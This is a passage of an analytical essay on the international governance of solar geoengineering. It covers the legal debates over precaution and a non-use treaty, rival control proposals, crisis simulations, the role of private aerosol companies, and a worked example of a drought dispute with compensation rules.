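A group of scholars led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh thinks that existing law settles the matter. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports their analysis, which the journal *Earth System Governance* published in November. Their argument starts from the duty of care, which international courts have tied to precaution. Precaution ordinarily holds back a risky activity until evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. The group argues that for solar geoengineering, only a programme large enough to impose the risks could provide such evidence. They conclude that precaution rules out development, outdoor experiments and deployment,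 but leaves ordinary climate research unrestricted.

In its response to a May 2026 working paper from the UN Environment Programme, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement relies on a recent opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which reversed the burden of proof in environmental cases. On that basis, a deployer would have to show that SAI was safe and governable, and people exposed to it would not have to prove otherwise.

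Jesse Reynolds, a legal scholar, argued in a 2021 book chapter that solar geoengineering could be consistent with international law. The UN climate convention gives this view some support. Under it, countries should take precautionary measures against the causes of climate change and to "mitigate its adverse effects", and should not postpone such measures merely because the science is uncertain. An aerosol layer that prevented deadly heatwaves could arguably be such a measure. *Geoengineering, the precautionary principle and the search for climate safety* (2025) notes the irony that supporters first proposed geoengineering as a precaution. The UN working paper took a middle position, finding that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable climate response but that precaution calls for globally coordinated oversight of research.

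The two sides disagree about whether to weigh the risk of SAI against the risk of warming. Supporters of non-use reject the comparison because they think the danger of warming is a reason to cut emissions. That is a good answer while deep cuts remain possible, but it is less helpful to a country that has cut its own emissions and still faces dangerous heat because others have not.

The case for non-use is stronger against deployment than against tiny experiments, since only a large programme could reveal SAI's regional effects. One cancelled study would have released a few kilograms of material, less than an ordinary flight emits, so the physical risk would have been very small. The better objection to such a study is the political prediction that it might build momentum towards deployment. The court opinions are advisory and concern states' duties over climate change in general, so neither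 side can claim a ruling on SAI.

### Rival proposals for control

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign supported by more than 600 academics, seeks a treaty under which governments would not fund the technology's development, permit outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy the technology or promote it in international bodies. *Solar Geoengineering* (2022), the article that launched the campaign, contends that nobody could govern the technology inclusively and justly within the current political system. The communities with the most to lose usually have the least say, and consulting them does not give them the power to refuse. Frank Biermann, who campaigns for the agreement, adds that expert commissions cannot resolve conflicts over values and acceptable risk, an objection that also applies to an algorithm that experts write.

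But a ban would need agreement among many of the same governments, and the UN climate conference in Antalya closed in November 2026 without agreeing on even its own main decision. Countries that didn't join a ban could also still inject aerosol. Campaigners can fairly reply that a ban would be easier to police, because inspectors would only have to find injected aerosol, whereas members of a joint programme would have to keep agreeing on how much to inject. Some sceptics of deployment still oppose the campaign's limits on research. Legal Planet's *Should there be a non use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2023) observes that many researchers who doubt deployment could ever be justified see a strong case for learning more.

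In *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, Talati (2025) calls for rules for research before anyone considers deployment, and uses two failed experiments to explain why. Harvard researchers proposed the first, SCoPEx, in 2014, but the university set up an independent advisory committee only in 2019. The team called off an equipment test in 2021 after opposition from Sami leaders in Sweden, and cancelled the experiment in 2024. In Alameda, California, another team sprayed sea salt from a ship's deck before local officials knew the project's full scope. The city council stopped the project, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. Talati warns that if open research cannot succeed, companies or armed forces will do the research in secret.

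This is a persuasive case for early oversight, but it leaves the decision about deployment for later. Talati sat on the SCoPEx committee and now serves on ARIA's oversight committee, which has authority only over projects ARIA funds. Talati acknowledges that no international body is both able and willing to govern the research. Supporters of non-use worry that well-run research would make deployment seem normal while most of the world still had no power to refuse it.

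Yahav and colleagues describe a scenario in which a coalition, with the United States and China at its core, sets and revises a permitted range for the forcing. Other countries may join. Either several air forces fly the missions or the members appoint a single operator. The paper presents this as an example and calls deployment premature. The great advantage of such a coalition is that it could run a common controller with a single target.

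An agreement on who controls SAI would have to last as long as the injections, which might need to continue for much longer than the Open Skies Treaty lasted. That treaty let rivals fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors for nearly two decades, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Yahav and colleagues attribute the withdrawals mainly to wider political disputes, since the inspections themselves worked. Countries that joined an SAI agreement later might also find that the founders had already chosen the target.

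Other writers expect states to act from strategic interest, whatever lawyers or scientists recommend. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, writes that the US and Chinese governments are beginning to treat changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security. The Planetary Security Initiative's *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026) summarises a French study that expects the growing influence of private actors to create difficulties for the European Union. Most climate simulations assume a benevolent global planner, and this view has the merit of avoiding that assumption.

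But strategic interest can also favour cooperation. A country that injected for decades would need others to tolerate it throughout, which is why the political scientist Joshua Horton wrote of a "logic of multilateralism". Self-interest also led Cold War rivals to accept limits on their nuclear weapons once satellites and inspections allowed each side to check the other.

### Negotiating under pressure

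Two studies funded by ARIA and led by the Centre for Future Generations explored how talks might go. The first, *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), drew on more than 100 interviews and on workshops with another 130 people. Separately, 22 experts used a structured method to identify the factors that would matter most. The result was four scenarios set in 2036. In one, an international agreement on restraint comes under pressure, and in another, a company prepares a large outdoor test. The others involve misinformation about an Arctic research programme and an unverifiable accusation of secret preparations.

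The scenarios suggested that politics might drive decisions more than climate science. They also showed that climate and security officials were discussing SAI separately, and that independent monitoring would help countries on every side of the argument. The experts did not find deployment plausible or defensible unless countries also cut emissions faster.

For the second study, Danielle Young of the University of Leeds and colleagues ran three two-day crisis simulations. The 35 participants were academics, policy experts, practitioners and people from civil society. They played governments and other actors with their own aims and red lines. According to ARIA, none of the simulations produced an agreement on how to govern SAI. Sovereignty and strategic competition drove the talks, and delegations used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. They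 often overlooked the scientific representatives, especially early on, and misinformation went unchecked. Countries unable to produce or verify evidence themselves could not take part on equal terms.

These results show convincingly how negotiations can break down, but they are weak evidence of how often they would. The participants were not serving leaders, and the organisers deliberately set the talks amid tensions like today's. *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026) describes the method as a way to study decisions in "non-ideal scenarios". Young had also co-written, with Möller, the essay that urged researchers to start from rivalry, so the design reflects that outlook.

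The most worrying result for algorithmic control is that delegates ignored the scientists in the room, because they could ignore a program's recommendation just as easily. Better evidence would not have resolved the conflicts of interest, as ARIA's programme director acknowledges, but it might have made false claims harder to sustain.

### Private companies and outside checks

Companies are already working on parts of a deployment. Stardust, the best funded, is developing particles of silica and calcium carbonate. It plans to win government contracts to make, disperse and monitor them, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. It has not disclosed the details of its outdoor tests. Make Sunsets, a much smaller company, sells "cooling credits" for releasing sulfur dioxide from balloons. Companies can fail much faster than an aerosol programme could safely end, and Kloosterman (2026), in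 *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reports that Make Sunsets has 13 months of cash left.

*Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust has also proposed safety rules, at a time when few others exist. One would require any system to allow both a rapid shutdown and a gradual one over "years to a decade". Waxman and colleagues accept that governments are responsible for setting such requirements. Even so, a company that writes the first draft can steer the debate towards standards that its own product meets. Stardust has lobbied the US government too. Its chief executive told DW, the German broadcaster, that the company was informing policymakers about its work and the need for oversight.

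In May 2026 Stardust posted six papers online, most of them written with university researchers. Experts gave mixed reactions in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*. David Keith welcomed the work on particle coatings but thought the dispersal technology was still a few orders of magnitude from practical use. Ali Akherati pointed out that Stardust had measured the chemistry at room temperature. In the cold stratosphere, he said, the particles would collect sulfuric acid, and their surfaces might become like those of sulfate droplets. Sandro Vattioni called for independent studies because the papers had not yet gone through peer review.

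Secrecy about the particles would weaken the proposed check on forcing. Inspectors would need to know how each particle scatters and absorbs light to estimate the layer's forcing from measurements. If the manufacturer kept that information to itself, it would in effect be checking its own product. A patent would obstruct inspectors less, because patent offices publish applications, usually after 18 months. But the patent's owner could still refuse to license other factories, leaving the programme dependent on one supplier, and injections could stop if that supplier went bankrupt.

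If a company kept the software secret, outsiders could see how much the operator injected but not whether the program was following the agreed objective. A contract could require the company to publish the code, deposit samples and optical data with several laboratories, and license a second manufacturer. Another agency should do the monitoring. Private firms already build weapons and satellites for governments without deciding how to use them, so a company's involvement need not give it control. But a firm that earned money on every tonne injected would profit from a colder target and a longer deployment, whichever council made the decision.

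### A drought and a demand to stop

Suppose SAI has been running for 20 years under the division of powers in the first table. After its monsoon fails two years in a row, a country blames the programme and demands an immediate halt. The next table shows how the dispute might proceed, with illustrative deadlines.

| Time after the complaint | Who acts | Evidence | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
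| One week | Any four governments | None required | A one-year freeze on increases |
| Two months | An independent monitoring office | Measurements of the aerosol layer, flight logs and the published code | A finding on whether the operator kept to its limits |
| Three months | An insurance fund | Rain gauges and satellites | A payment, whatever the cause |
| One year | A scientific panel | Several climate models | An estimate of how far SAI changed the odds of drought |
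| The following council meeting | The council | The monitoring and panel reports | No change, different injection latitudes, lower limits or a phase-out |

The country would get a freeze within a week and an answer about the operator's conduct within two months. It would not get the immediate halt it requested, because of the risk of termination shock.

Yahav and colleagues would let the monitoring result settle the legal claim. If the forcing had stayed within the permitted range, a country's claim would have no basis under the agreement, even if its drought was real. This rule would settle claims quickly and discourage false accusations, but a country would also have no claim if the agreed programme itself had reduced its rain. Waxman and colleagues ask for control of each hemisphere's forcing to within 0.2 watts per square metre. They estimate that an imbalance of that size would move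 the tropical rain belt by about 0.2° of latitude and change monsoon rainfall by about 0.7%, so an operator could obey the rules and still change the monsoon slightly.

Compensation needs a different test, and the choice of test can matter more than the science. For example, a region's annual rainfall might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15% of the average. If a drought is a year with less than 75% of the average rainfall before SAI, the region has about 4.8 droughts a century without SAI. If SAI lowers the average by 3%, the region has about 7.1. SAI then causes about 2.3 droughts a century, or one in three of the total, but nobody can tell which ones.

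| Rule | Payments per century, in full drought losses |
|---|---|
| The region must show that SAI probably caused the drought | 0 |
| The programme must rule out that SAI caused the drought | 7.1 |
| The programme pays one-third of every loss | 2.3 |
| Insurance pays for every drought, whatever the cause | 7.1 |

Under the first rule, which resembles an ordinary lawsuit, the region would lose every time, because each drought is more likely to be natural than caused by the injections. Paying one-third matches the harm best on average, but it depends on the panel's estimate of the 3% change, and the rainfall record would be too noisy to confirm that estimate in time.

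Space law offers a precedent for paying compensation without proof of fault. A state that launches a satellite is liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground, and the Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after one crashed there in 1978. But investigators can identify a satellite's wreckage, and they cannot trace missing rain to its cause in the same way. Insurance avoids this problem by paying whenever rainfall drops below an agreed level. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, already insures governments against drought in a similar way. In this example, about two-thirds of the money would cover droughts that would have happened anyway. The programme's richer members might accept that expense to avoid decades of litigation.

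The panel would need members whom the affected country trusted, and the country would need money to run its own analysis. Otherwise the country, like some delegations in the simulations, would be unable to check the evidence. It should also be able to insist on climate models other than the one behind the controller.

The council might still vote to continue. If the objecting country hosted one of five airfields, it could ground a fifth of the flights until the other four replaced them. If it hosted none, it would have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions or allies. A great power in the same position could probably force a change of target without waiting for the panel.
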